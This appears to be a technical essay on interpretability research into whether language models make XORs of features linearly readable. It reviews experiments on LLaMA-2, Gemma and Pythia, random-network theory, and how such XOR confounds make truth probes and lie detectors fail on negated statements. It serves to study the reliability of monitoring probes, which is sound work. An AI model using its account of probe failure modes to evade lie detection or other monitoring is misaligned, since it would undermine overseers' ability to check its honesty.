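In the banana result, the probe that fits detects the XOR of the appended word and the answer ("banana" with "positive" or "shed" with "negative"). The loss would penalise a probe that detected only the word, because the word is the same in both prompts of a pair and the probe would give both the same probability. The other two methods need a combination too. They work on the difference between the two activations of a pair, and the word would cancel out if it contributed the same vector to both. But principal component analysis found the word on the first component, so an interaction between word and answer must have been the largest source of variation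 in those differences.

Marks, whose work with Tegmark supplied the city statements, did not believe that a linear probe could have learned such an XOR, because he had never seen one in his plots of many sets of true and false statements. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the banana paper, replied that he had seen it in plots that the paper did not include. He argued that the preprocessing removes whatever a linear probe could read about the answer word on its own, but leaves its XOR with the other word. He suggested that a model might store the XOR because, with directions for *a*, *b* and their XOR, later layers can read off any logical function of the two. Shah thought the pattern would recur in other natural settings, but he called this speculation and did not expect it to hold for arbitrary features. Marks then ran experiments to try to prove him wrong.

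### Alice, Bob and the cities

In January 2024, Marks used 1,500 statements about city locations and their 1,500 negations. He added the prefix "Alice:" to half of the affirmative statements and to the negations of that half, and "Bob:" to the rest. Each statement then had three features: whether it began with "Alice:" (has_alice), whether it contained "not" (has_not), and whether it was true. For example, "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" is true with has_alice on and has_not off, and "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States" is false with has_alice off and has_not on.

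The important target was the XOR of has_alice and has_not, which Marks chose because a model has no evident reason to compute it. Nothing about a city becomes more or less likely when Alice makes a negated statement or Bob an affirmative one. The design also prevents a probe from predicting the XOR from a statement's content, because each statement and its negation begin with the same name and so have opposite XOR values.

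Marks ran the text through LLaMA-2-13B, took the residual stream at layer 14 over the final full stop, and trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the data. Testing on the held-out 20 per cent matters more than usual because the vectors have 5,120 dimensions and there were about 2,400 training statements, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the training set, even a meaningless one.

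The probes for XORs classified the held-out statements perfectly or nearly so. This included the probe for has_alice XOR has_not, which had a baseline of 75 per cent. With about 600 test statements, chance would move accuracy a couple of points from that baseline. Accuracy was also perfect or nearly so when the name came at the end of the statement and Marks read the activation at the name itself, and when the prompts were random generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, a probe for has_alice XOR has_not did no better than the baseline, so the probe's own flexibility does not explain the result.

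Marks also ran a test closer to a repair that a dataset builder might try. He subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative statements with their own mean. The two groups then had the same mean, so by the theorem in *LEACE* a linear probe could no longer learn has_not. Linear probes could still accurately classify both has_alice XOR has_not and the XOR of has_not and truth.

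The formula for **x** shows why. Within the affirmative statements, *b* is constant, so centring removes *b* **n**. But *ab* equals *a* there, which is +1 for half of the statements and −1 for the other half, so it averages zero and centring leaves *ab* **u** unchanged. The same happens within the negated statements. Erasing a covariate's own direction therefore doesn't remove a confound that depends on the covariate's combination with another variable. The banana experiment's preprocessing failed to remove the XOR for the same reason.

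He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, report a related failure in image embeddings. They applied the LEACE eraser, which gives two groups the same overall mean, to embeddings of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. An attacker using only the embeddings then did worse than one using only the diagnosis, which suggested that the erasure had worked. Within each diagnosis, however, chest tubes remained detectable. The cause is partly different from the one in Marks's data, because chest tubes are strongly correlated with the diagnosis, a collapsed lung. Erasure can then leave differences between and within diagnoses that cancel in the overall means. The paper also reports the same kind of leakage in all four general vision models tested on photographs of faces. In both cases, a check on overall group means misses information that is detectable when a second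 variable is held fixed.

### Attempts that fell short

One researcher had less success finding XORs with Marks's recipe. They used an internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, prefixing each review with "Alice" or "Bob" and probing for the XOR of name and sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment each exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75 per cent. The researcher described the result as low-confidence and the setting as not exactly comparable.

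A probe could get the same 75 per cent with no XOR direction if it read both features perfectly. The proper baseline is probably a little lower, because sentiment is not perfectly readable. If a probe reads the name without error and the sentiment with 90 per cent accuracy, the best rule that uses them separately gets about 70 per cent. So the activations may have contained a trace of the combination, but one much weaker than Marks found. This may be partly because sentiment spread over a whole review is a vaguer feature than a single word such as "not".

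In Pythia-70m, probes for an XOR exceeded 75 per cent accuracy only at the last layer and only at one stage of training. The model has about 70 million parameters, so it has less spare capacity than larger models.

Marks also reran part of his own work after other researchers noticed that some accuracies on the shuffled model were well below 50 per cent, which is strange for a probe trained on any sensible loss. The cause was probably how the data was split. If a dataset contains exactly five true and five false statements about India, and the training portion includes more of the true ones, the test portion must include more of the false ones, so a probe that learns this imbalance will do worse than chance. This flaw lowers accuracy, so it does not explain the near-perfect XOR scores. The rerun used 10,000 inputs, each made of random generated text, a likely or unlikely next word, "true"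 or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". Marks regarded it mostly as a sanity check, which confirmed that the very low accuracies went away with more data. He was surprised by how poorly the probes identified whether the second-last word was "true", and attributed this to reading the activations at the last word. He also thought a deeper investigation would need features not tied to single words.

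Lee and Kondor also found that linear probes do poorly on subject–verb agreement in three Pythia models. Agreement is an XOR-like property, since it depends on whether the subject and the verb are both singular or both plural. A linear classifier on the scores of simpler probes reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, while one that could multiply the scores reached 0.90 to 0.96, which confirms the geometry of the square. But they paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence, to stop the classifier from recognising sentences, so the model had never processed the two words together and could not have computed their combination. The result therefore doesn't show what a model does with features that occur in the same text.

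### A combination that forms over the layers

The clearest measurement by depth comes from a small experiment in Leung (2026). *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* probed Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about one billion parameters, for the sentiment of short templated phrases. The first probe detected whether the adjective was positive or negative. It was perfect on held-out words at layer 0, the input embedding, before the model had done any computation, because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" already lie close together there.

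The second target was sentiment after negation, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. This is the XOR of the adjective's polarity and the presence of a negation. Neither alone predicts the label, and a classifier given only which words were present scored at chance. Leung trained on 192 prompts and tested on 64, averaging the activations over each prompt.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
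|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

From layer 8 on, accuracy stayed at the ceiling. The theorem about class means predicts the starting value of 0.500, because an average of word embeddings is close to a sum of an adjective part and a negation part, so the two classes have nearly the same mean. With 64 test prompts, the standard error near chance is about 0.06, so the fluctuations over the first three layers are hard to interpret. Accuracy is at the 75 per cent baseline at layer 4 and first exceeds it at layer 5. The evidence for a readable combination therefore starts around layer 5, somewhat later than a comparison with chance would suggest.

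A control probe trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance throughout. Leung cautions that the curve shows when a probe can read the combination, not where or how the model computes it. Since accuracy is 1.000 over most of the model, the experiment also cannot measure how far apart the classes are.

Leung's experiment is weaker evidence about arbitrary combinations than Marks's, because working out whether "not terrible" is praise helps a language model predict the next words. Computing has_alice XOR has_not has no such use, but the evidence that models make it linearly readable comes mainly from one model and from features that single words reveal. It is therefore reasonable to expect some combinations of covariates like topic and polarity in a probing dataset to be readable in a model of moderate size, but unreasonable to expect all of them, or to expect them at every layer.

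### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to have planted an XOR confound in a probe's training data and measured how far the probe's accuracy falls when the pattern disappears. Farquhar and colleagues came close, but they trained their probes without labels. Their banana experiment shows that an unsupervised method can end up detecting only such a feature, but not how much the feature would distort a probe trained on labelled examples.

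von Klinski and colleagues measured damage to supervised probes, but from one confounder at a time. As well as testing earlier probes, they trained a new one on data that included replies conflicting with the instructions, so that truth no longer went together with compliance. It had a perfect AUROC on all three of their datasets that separate truth from a single confounder. They also tested it on a role-play dataset in which truth is anti-correlated with both compliance and the likelihood of the reply, and there it reached 0.976, by far the best of the probes tested. They point out that the perfect scores should surprise no one, since they built the training data to pull these concepts apart. Still, the comparison shows that the composition of the training data can make a large difference to a supervised probe.

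The corresponding test for a combination would be easy to run, because Marks's statements already come with a name, a polarity and a truth value. A researcher could select statements so that truth matches the XOR of name and polarity 70 per cent of the time, with each variable balanced on its own. They could then train a probe on this selection and score it on the original, jointly balanced set. The drop in accuracy would depend mainly on how long **u** is compared with **v**. The accuracies in this section are little help in estimating that ratio, because a probe can read a very short direction perfectly if the noise along it is small.

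## Why XORs become readable and how strong they are

A linear probe's accuracy on an XOR shows that the direction **u** exists, but it doesn't measure how salient **u** is, meaning how much the activations vary along it. Salience matters because an XOR confound's effect on a difference-of-means probe grows with the square of the length of **u**. An XOR a tenth as salient as truth has a hundredth of truth's effect on the scores, even in the 100/0 dataset.

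*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Klindt, 2026) makes a related point about vision models. Any rich enough set of features, even a random one, eventually allows an accurate linear readout. A probe can therefore be highly accurate whether the property dominates the representation or takes up a small part of it.

### What the activations show

In Marks's Alice-and-Bob data, the XOR of the name and the presence of "not" was less salient than either feature. He ran principal component analysis, which finds directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The presence of "not" appeared on the first component and the name on the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component on.

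The ranking doesn't show how much the components differ in variance. The sixth component can hold at most a sixth of the total variance, but the third might hold barely more than the sixth. One researcher who looked at the plots doubted that the difference in spread was large enough to explain why probes usually transfer as well as they do. The researcher also said that the XOR classes still overlapped in the plots, so separating them might take further components with less variance.

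In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured interactions directly in six language models with roughly 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, they averaged the activations for each word in each class. They then split each average into a part for the word, a part for the class, and a remainder specific to the combination. With two words and two classes, the remainder is the *ab***u** term of the earlier formula. The table gives each part's share of the squared length late in the models.

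| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Combination | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The combination's share was below 1 per cent in the input embeddings and grew with depth, as readability did in Leung's experiment with negated adjectives.

For nouns and verbs, the interaction between word and class has a larger effect than class alone, so basic features are not always stronger than their interactions. But the class effect lies along a single direction, while the interaction of 78 words with two classes can spread over as many as 77, so it may still be weak along any one of them. Houghton and colleagues also rescaled every dimension to equal variance first, which a probe on raw activations would not do. And distinguishing the noun "walk" from the verb is useful to a model, so the result is little evidence about pairs as arbitrary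 as a speaker's name and a negation.

### Chance and the shuffled network

A model might have a direction for the XOR of an arbitrary pair of features by chance. By a middle layer, the activations have passed through many linear maps and nonlinear functions, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, one direction might happen to separate the XOR. Such a direction would probably have low salience, which fits Marks's plots.

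Marks tested whether the architecture alone could explain the near-perfect XOR scores on LLaMA-2-13B by shuffling the model's weights along the last dimension of each parameter array. This destroys what the model has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes on the shuffled model could still read the name and the negation, because even a scrambled model gives the word "Alice" the same embedding every time, but they could not read whether a statement was true. They also failed to beat the 75 per cent baseline on the XOR, so the architecture alone does not explain the trained model's scores.

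The control does not rule out other by-product explanations. One critic objected that a scrambled network lacks the general-purpose representations that training produces, so the probe's failure on it is little evidence about what a trained network produces as a side effect. The test could also have missed a weak XOR, because Marks had fewer training statements than the probe had weights.

### Random layers and repeated features

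Another researcher tested a cleaner version of the chance hypothesis by passing vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised layers of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer added its output to its input, as in a language model. A linear probe could read XORs from the result when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when every entry was a separate feature. Language models often store features redundantly, though perhaps less so than in this experiment.

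A theory of very wide random networks suggests why repetition matters. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) considers *d* binary features, with every combination of values equally common. It proves that the average strength of an XOR in such a network depends only on how many features the XOR joins. For an XOR of *k* features, the squared length of its vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*ᵏ as *d* grows.

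For a single ReLU layer without biases and with *d* input features, their formula gives a squared length of about 1/(2*d*) for a feature and 1/(π*d*²) for an XOR of two. The XOR's vector is therefore about 0.8/√*d* times as long as the feature's, or 25 per cent as long with 10 features and 8 per cent with 100. Copying the input doesn't change this result, because the theory depends only on the angle between two inputs and the average size of their entries. A vector of 1,000 entries made from 10 features therefore behaves like one with 10 entries, which fits the experiment. Passing the input along unchanged, as the experiment did, strengthens the features but not the XORs.

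These calculations describe untrained networks. They show that XORs can arise without serving any purpose, and that they weaken as the layer represents more independent features.

### Interference between features

A trained network could also produce XORs because it computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Suppose it writes *a* with the vector **t**₊ when *b* is +1 and with **t**₋ when *b* is −1. The contribution of *a* to the activation is then

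*a*(**t**₊ + **t**₋)/2 + *ab*(**t**₊ − **t**₋)/2.

The second term is an XOR direction. Its length is half the length of the difference between the two vectors, so a small but consistent distortion produces a readable XOR with low salience.

XORs could become readable through attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the tokens, so if the same head helps to fetch both the name and the negation, fetching one leaves less attention for the other. The researcher who proposed this account suggested switching off the heads that carry a feature to check whether the XOR is still readable, and training a small model on data that give it no reason to compute XORs.

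Houghton and colleagues ran something close to the second test. They trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word's form, class and context determined the probabilities of the next word. In some of these languages, form and class contributed separately and their combination added nothing. A network with a linear hidden layer cannot represent an interaction when trained on such a language, but networks with ReLU neurons had a detectable one in 45 per cent of runs, against the 5 per cent expected from false positives. The interaction was small. At the widest layer, its median share of the squared length was 0.56 per cent, which makes it roughly 7.5 per cent as long as the rest.

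### Combinations the model can use

Shah's original explanation was that XORs are useful to later layers. This is plausible for "not", whose effect depends on the words around it, but much less plausible for the XOR of "true" and "banana", which Marks could also read.

The explanation could still hold if early layers compute many combinations whether or not later layers will need them. A researcher who favoured this view noted that, if it is right, useless XORs should fade as a model approaches perfect prediction, and also in models that developers have trained to be sparse or distilled into smaller ones. Nobody appears to have published tests of these predictions on data like Marks's.

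Marks favored an explanation that combines usefulness and accident. It is useful for a model to detect that a first name is "Michael" and a last name is "Jordan", and a direction that represents this conjunction also makes the XOR readable. For arbitrary pairs, a probe might add up weak signals from many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination. The shuffled network can't test this explanation because it computes nothing useful. Marks still found the explanation surprising, because near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or a few with very little noise.

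### A circuit for AND that also yields XOR

Newgas shows in detail how one useful computation makes others available, using a toy network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs. The network has 100 inputs, three of which are on at a time, and typically 1,000 ReLU neurons, from which a linear readout has to recover all 4,950 ANDs. That is too few neurons for each pair to have its own, and training found a solution in which every neuron contributes to every AND.

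Each neuron gives each input one of two weights, typically 0.1 (about three-quarters of the time) or −0.25, with no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows each class's output with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

| Weights on the two inputs | Share of neurons | Output: neither on | First on | Second on | Both on | Readout for first input | Readout for XOR |
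|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 8/3 | 20/3 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 | 20/3 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8/3 | −40/3 |

Multiplying each class's output by its readout weight and adding the results gives exactly 1 when the target is true and 0 when it is false. (The paper labels the second input's readout as the first's, which doesn't affect the sizes.) Since the four output patterns are linearly independent, any function of the two inputs can be read out with some set of weights. This includes XOR, even though the network was trained only for AND.

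But reading the XOR takes larger weights. The length of its readout vector, the square root of the sum of squared weights, is 16.3, against 6.8 for a single input, a ratio of 2.4. Probe builders usually penalize the squared weights, and this penalty is nearly six times as large for the XOR. Newgas argues that such a penalty will tend to favour a probe for the feature itself over one for the XOR when both fit the training data. If the penalty applies to individual neurons, the ratio of lengths rises to about 3.5, because the XOR's largest weight falls on the rarest class and is spread over the fewest neurons.

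The result depends on the penalty. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and Newgas notes that it may favour the XOR for some proportions of positive and negative weights. With the values in the table, it still favours the single input, whose absolute weights add up to 13.3, compared with 26.7 for the XOR.

Training often fails to produce this circuit when ten or more inputs are on at once, particularly when neurons are scarce. The network instead adds the two inputs and multiplies by 0.4, which approximates AND poorly and contains no XOR. Freezing the first layer at random weights gives much the same readout pattern as the circuit. This seems to conflict with the shuffled LLaMA result, but the toy network receives clean inputs with only three on, while the shuffled model has to carry the features through about 14 layers, along with everything else in the text,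 before the probe reads them.

### How many XORs fit

A model can't make all XORs readable, however they arise. Suppose it has *n* binary features and every combination of their values can occur. There are 2ⁿ combinations and 2ⁿ XORs, one for each subset of the features, including single features and the empty subset. They form a square table with a row for each XOR and a column for each combination, where each entry is +1 or −1 according to the XOR's value.

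The values of the XORs form a table of signs, with a row for each XOR and a column for each input. If linear probes could read every XOR without error, each entry would have the same sign as the dot product of that XOR's probe weights and that input's activation vector. The table of these dot products has rank at most *D*, the number of dimensions in the activations. The sign-rank of a table is the smallest rank of any real-valued table with the same signs, so *D* would have to be at least the sign-rank of the XOR table.

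A theorem by Forster, which *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) restates, puts the sign-rank of an *N* × *N* table at no less than *N* divided by its spectral norm, the most by which multiplying by the table can stretch a vector. Any two rows of the XOR table are at right angles, so its spectral norm is √*N*. With *N* = 2ⁿ, this gives

*D* ≥ 2ⁿ / 2^(*n*/2) = 2^(*n*/2).

Making every XOR readable takes at least 2¹² = 4,096 dimensions for 24 features and at least 2^12.5 ≈ 5,793 for 25. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, so it could do this for at most 24 features. Giving each probe a bias adds at most one dimension, so the limit stays at 24. The theorem does not guarantee that 24 is achievable.

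This rules out the strongest hypothesis Marks considered, that whenever a model makes two features readable, it also makes their XOR readable. Applying that rule repeatedly would produce the XOR of every subset of features, and a language model surely tracks more than 24 independent features.

Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, prove that if each probe may err on a small fixed share of cases, the number of dimensions needed grows far more slowly than 2^(*n*/2) once *n* is large. Their upper bound is *n* raised to a power proportional to √*n*. For 24 features this bound is too large to be useful, since even with a constant of proportionality of 1 it would be nearly six million dimensions.

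Most features are also absent from any given text, which reduces the number of dimensions needed to read them all. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to read all of them linearly to within a fixed error. If the model also stored the AND of each pair as a feature, at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2 features would be present at once, and a number of dimensions proportional to *k*⁴ log *m* would be enough. The XOR of any pair could then be read linearly from the two features and their AND. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) finds that the requirement grows only in proportion to the number of features present if the guarantee may fail occasionally, which would reduce *k*⁴ to *k*². So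 there may be room for the XORs of many pairs, although these results don't show that training puts them there.

### Do XORs of more features fade?

Shah conjectured that XORs of more features are weaker. If XORs are by-products, an XOR of three features should be rarer or weaker than an XOR of two. If models compute XORs because they are useful, combinations of many features are seldom useful enough to compute.

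Marks objected to the second argument. He said that the XORs he had found were already useless, so a model that computes them must be following a general rule, and something has to stop it from applying that rule to the resulting XORs. That would seem to require a record of which features are basic. Shah replied that the model doesn't need a record, because if it gives large weights to the features it needs most, it will automatically represent the others more weakly.

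The theory of random networks mostly supports the conjecture. Under Yang and Salman's formula, each additional feature divides the squared length of an XOR's direction by roughly the total number of features. They also prove that an XOR never becomes stronger when two more features join it, though adding a single feature can make it stronger or weaker. A ReLU layer without biases has no direction for an XOR of three features but does have one for four. With 100 features, the four-feature direction is about a hundredth as long as the direction for a pair. Networks that use the error function as their nonlinearity and have no biases have directions for XORs of three features but not two. With large weights and 32 layers, their XORs of odd numbers of features are all equally strong.

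Each XOR of *k* features fades as the total number of features grows, but the number of such XORs grows about as fast as their squared lengths shrink. In the ReLU layer, all the pairwise XORs together have about a third of the variance of all the single features, however many features there are.

Newgas reaches a similar conclusion from the toy network. Three inputs divide the neurons into eight classes, which is enough to read any function of the three, but the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. Nobody appears to have measured how much shorter the direction for a three-feature XOR is than for a two-feature XOR in a language model. Marks's statements could be used for this, since each has three binary features.

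## Combinations missing from the training data, and the case of truth and negation

The interaction confounds described so far are XORs of two covariates, such as topic and polarity, and joint balance prevents a probe from relying on them. A model can also represent the XOR of a covariate and the label, such as polarity and truth. Balancing the labels has no effect on this kind of XOR. Its influence on the probe depends on whether the training data contain both values of the covariate, and in what proportions.

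### Balance without coverage

Joint balance doesn't guarantee that every combination appears in the data. Suppose a dataset builder collects 400 affirmative statements, 200 about geography and 200 about biology, and half of each group are true. A classifier that sees only topic and polarity scores 0.5, but the dataset has no negated statements about either topic.

| Statement | True? | Negated? | Right country? |
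|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Porto is in Portugal. | yes | no | yes |
| The city of Porto is in Kenya. | no | no | no |
| The city of Porto is not in Portugal. | no | yes | yes |
| The city of Porto is not in Kenya. | yes | yes | no |

The last column is the XOR of the two before it. For affirmative statements, it is identical to the truth column, so a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects a matching country make the same predictions. Statisticians call two such features aliased. Adding more affirmative statements doesn't separate them, even with topic and length carefully balanced. For negated statements, the two columns are opposites, so a probe that detects a matching country gets every one wrong.

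Balance and coverage constrain different averages. With truth *y* and polarity *b* each coded as +1 or −1, as before, joint balance makes the average of *yb* zero. The association between the label *y* and the XOR *yb* is the average of *y* · *yb*, which equals the average of *b* because *y*² is 1. This association is 1 if every statement is affirmative and 0 if half are negated, whatever the labels are.

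### What remains when the covariate flips

Leaving topic aside, write the activation of a statement as

**x** = **x**₀ + *y* **v** + *b* **n** + *yb* **r** + noise,

where **v** and **n** are the directions for truth and polarity, as before, and **r** is the direction for their XOR. Assume that **v** and **r** are at right angles and that the noise is equally strong in every direction.

If every training statement is affirmative, *b* is always 1, and true and false statements differ only along **v** + **r**. The difference-of-means probe points in that direction. So does logistic regression, which gains nothing from a tilt when the noise is equal all round. In a negated statement *b* is −1, and truth enters the activation as *y*(**v** − **r**). Truth therefore moves the probe's score in proportion to

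(**v** + **r**) · (**v** + **r**) = |**v**|² + |**r**|² for affirmative statements, and

(**v** + **r**) · (**v** − **r**) = |**v**|² − |**r**|² for negated ones.

Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the signal that survives the flip:

(|**v**|² − |**r**|²) / (|**v**|² + |**r**|²).

The lengths |**v**| and |**r**| are the saliences of truth and of the XOR. For a probe that is 97.7 per cent accurate on affirmative statements, the table shows the calculated accuracy on negated ones.

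| Salience of the XOR relative to truth | Surviving signal | Accuracy on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 71.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 11.5% |

An XOR a quarter as salient as truth does almost no harm, but an equally salient one reduces the probe to chance accuracy. If the XOR is more salient than truth, the probe ranks statements backwards. The damage also depends on the noise. If the noise were half as strong, a probe with 0.6 of its signal left would still be 99.2 per cent accurate. These figures assume that polarity alone doesn't move the score. If **n** is not at right angles to the probe, all the negated scores shift by the same amount, which can greatly reduce accuracy at a fixed cut-off but leaves the AUROC among negated statements unchanged.

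Affirmative statements separate into true and false along **v** + **r**, and negated statements along **v** − **r**. The surviving share is also the cosine of the angle between these two axes, so a researcher can estimate it from a plot. If **v** and **r** are not at right angles, only the denominator of the share changes, so the ranking still switches from correct to inverted where the two saliences are equal.

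### A few examples of the missing kind

Now suppose that a share *q* of the training statements are negated, with half of them true. The mean over the true statements minus the mean over the false ones is again twice the average of *y***x**. The truth term contributes 2**v**. The polarity term contributes nothing because *yb* averages zero, and the XOR term contributes 2**r** times the average of *b*, which is (1 − *q*) − *q*. So

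**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻ = 2[**v** + (1 − 2*q*) **r**].

The XOR component shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2*q* and disappears only when the two polarities are equally common, so adding a few negated statements does little to reduce it. If truth and the XOR are equally salient, truth affects the scores of negated statements only a ninth as much as those of affirmative ones when a tenth of the statements are negated, and a third as much when a quarter are. If the XOR is twice as salient as truth, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones when *q* is below 37.5 per cent.

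Linear discriminant analysis does better here, as it did on the 70/30 dataset, because the XOR now varies within each class. When a tenth of the examples are negated, **v** and **r** have length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it gives **r** 0.59 times the weight it gives **v**, compared with 0.8 times for the difference of means. If the noise variance is a tenth as large, the ratio falls to 0.17. A few examples of the missing kind can therefore help a good deal if the activations have little noise and the method uses the variation within classes, but with no such examples, every method has the same problem.

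### A new problem or an old one

Marks discussed constant covariates in January 2024, alongside his Alice-and-Bob experiments. He argued that if a model represented every XOR as strongly as the features that make it up, a linear probe should fail whenever any feature took one value in training and the other in testing. For example, a sentiment probe trained on film reviews would fall to chance on product reviews. But probes often transfer fairly well, and they usually get worse gradually as the test data move further from the training data.

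The formula accounts for the gradual decline if many covariates are constant in training and each has its own weak XOR with the label. The probe then points along **v** plus all of the XOR directions, and each covariate that flips changes the sign of one contribution. Suppose there are 25 such covariates, each with an XOR direction a fifth as long as **v** and at right angles to the others. If five of them flip, 0.8 of the signal remains. If ten flip, 0.6 remains, and if all 25 flip, the signal is gone. This example leaves out XORs of the label with two or more covariates. A single weak XOR does little harm, but the probe can still fail on a test set that differs from the training set in many ways.

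Marks considered this a qualitatively new reason for probes to fail. Researchers already worried about features that correlate with the label, such as the word "China" in his city statements. Here the covariate doesn't vary, so it correlates with nothing, but it still changes what the probe learns. To avoid this failure, a probe builder would need training data that vary in every feature the model represents.

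Shah thought the problem was familiar and pointed to his earlier work on agents that pursue the wrong goal after training. In one example, an agent trained in a simple game where monsters were almost always present and then played without them. Marks replied that this agent had learned an ordinary correlation, since picking up shields went with a high score while monsters were around. He predicted that the agent would stop picking up shields if they became useless during training. An agent that had learned the XOR of "monster present" and "high score" would, he thought, be a stranger failure. But he conceded that one could describe the probing problem as a spurious correlation between the label and its XOR with the constant covariate. Shah answered that this was exactly how he would describe it.

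Shah is right about the mathematics, since the XOR is a feature that correlates perfectly with the label in training. He also offered two reasons why a more salient label might protect the probe. The first was that training might find the label's direction alone, or very nearly, though he said he didn't know what the theory predicts. That doesn't happen in the model above, because the training data contain only the sum **v** + **r** and nothing separates its two parts. The second reason is correct, since a salient label can outweigh the reversed XOR, so that the probe still classifies every statement correctly but with less confidence.

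Marks's remaining points are practical. The usual check for a confound, which measures how well each recorded covariate predicts the label, can't detect this problem. He also saw no way to control for arbitrary combinations of features by adding data, so dataset builders have to hope that most of them aren't salient. Shah expected that they aren't. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how strong these XORs are, which varies by covariate.

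In Marks's transfer tests on LLaMA-2-13B, a truth probe trained only on statements that began with "Alice:" transferred well to statements that began with "Bob:", but one trained on affirmative statements transferred much less well to negated ones. In both cases a covariate was constant in training. Linear probes could read XORs almost perfectly throughout this dataset, so readability doesn't explain the difference. The likely explanation is salience, since there is little reason for a model to process the truth of a sentence differently when Alice is the speaker, whereas "not" reverses the sentence's meaning.

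### Truth probes on negated statements

Researchers had noticed that truth probes can fail on negated statements before anyone connected the failure with XORs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the truth probes from an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30B. These probes were small multilayer neural networks, which can learn more than linear probes can. They trained the probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, almost all of them affirmative, and then tested them on a held-out subject. Accuracy on scientific facts was between 0.81 and 0.83, depending on the LLaMA layer. It fell to between 0.37 and 0.41 on negations of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing. For statements about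 companies, negation reduced accuracy from between 0.72 and 0.77 to between 0.43 and 0.56.

They then added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, together with the affirmative versions of the scientific facts. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 0.53 and 0.60, which they found surprisingly poor, though the expression 1 − 2*q* makes it less surprising. The training data included about 16,000 other statements, so roughly 3 per cent were negated, which would shrink the XOR component of a difference-of-means probe by less than 7 per cent. The networks improved more than this, as expected of a method that can fit a minority of the examples separately, but they remained far less accurate on negated facts than on affirmative statements.

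Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that goes along with truth in affirmative statements and not in general. A more specific account came in 2024 from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations in several models, among them Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Their model of a statement's activation is

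**μ** + *τ* **t**_G + *τp* **t**_P,

where **μ** is the mean for the statement's topic and polarity, and *τ* and *p* are its truth value and polarity, coded like *y* and *b*. The general direction **t**_G separates true from false whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P separates them one way in affirmative statements and the other way in negated ones.

This is the formula used above, with **t**_G in place of **v** and **t**_P in place of **r**. The product *τp* is the XOR of truth and negation, up to a sign. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along **t**_G + **t**_P, and its performance on negated statements depends on which of these two vectors is longer. Bürger and colleagues estimated **t**_G from both polarities and used it to build a lie detector. The detector was 95 per cent accurate on simple lies and 82 per cent on more complex, realistic ones,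 11 or 12 points better than an earlier method. In their conference slides, a linear classifier reached 93.8 per cent on lies the model told in 52 realistic scenarios.

### Which feature is the XOR

In the table of statements about Porto, each of the last three columns is the XOR of the other two, so truth is just as much the XOR of "right country" and "negated". Calling **t**_P the XOR direction treats truth as the basic feature and the XOR as a by-product, but that is a choice. Treating "right country" as basic may describe the model's computation more naturally, because the model has to work out whether Porto goes with Portugal before it can apply the "not".

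Marks and Tegmark suggested that a model might represent a feature such as "close association", which links Beijing with China in any sentence that mentions both. Such a feature correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The probability of a text follows the same pattern. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the log probability the model assigned was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

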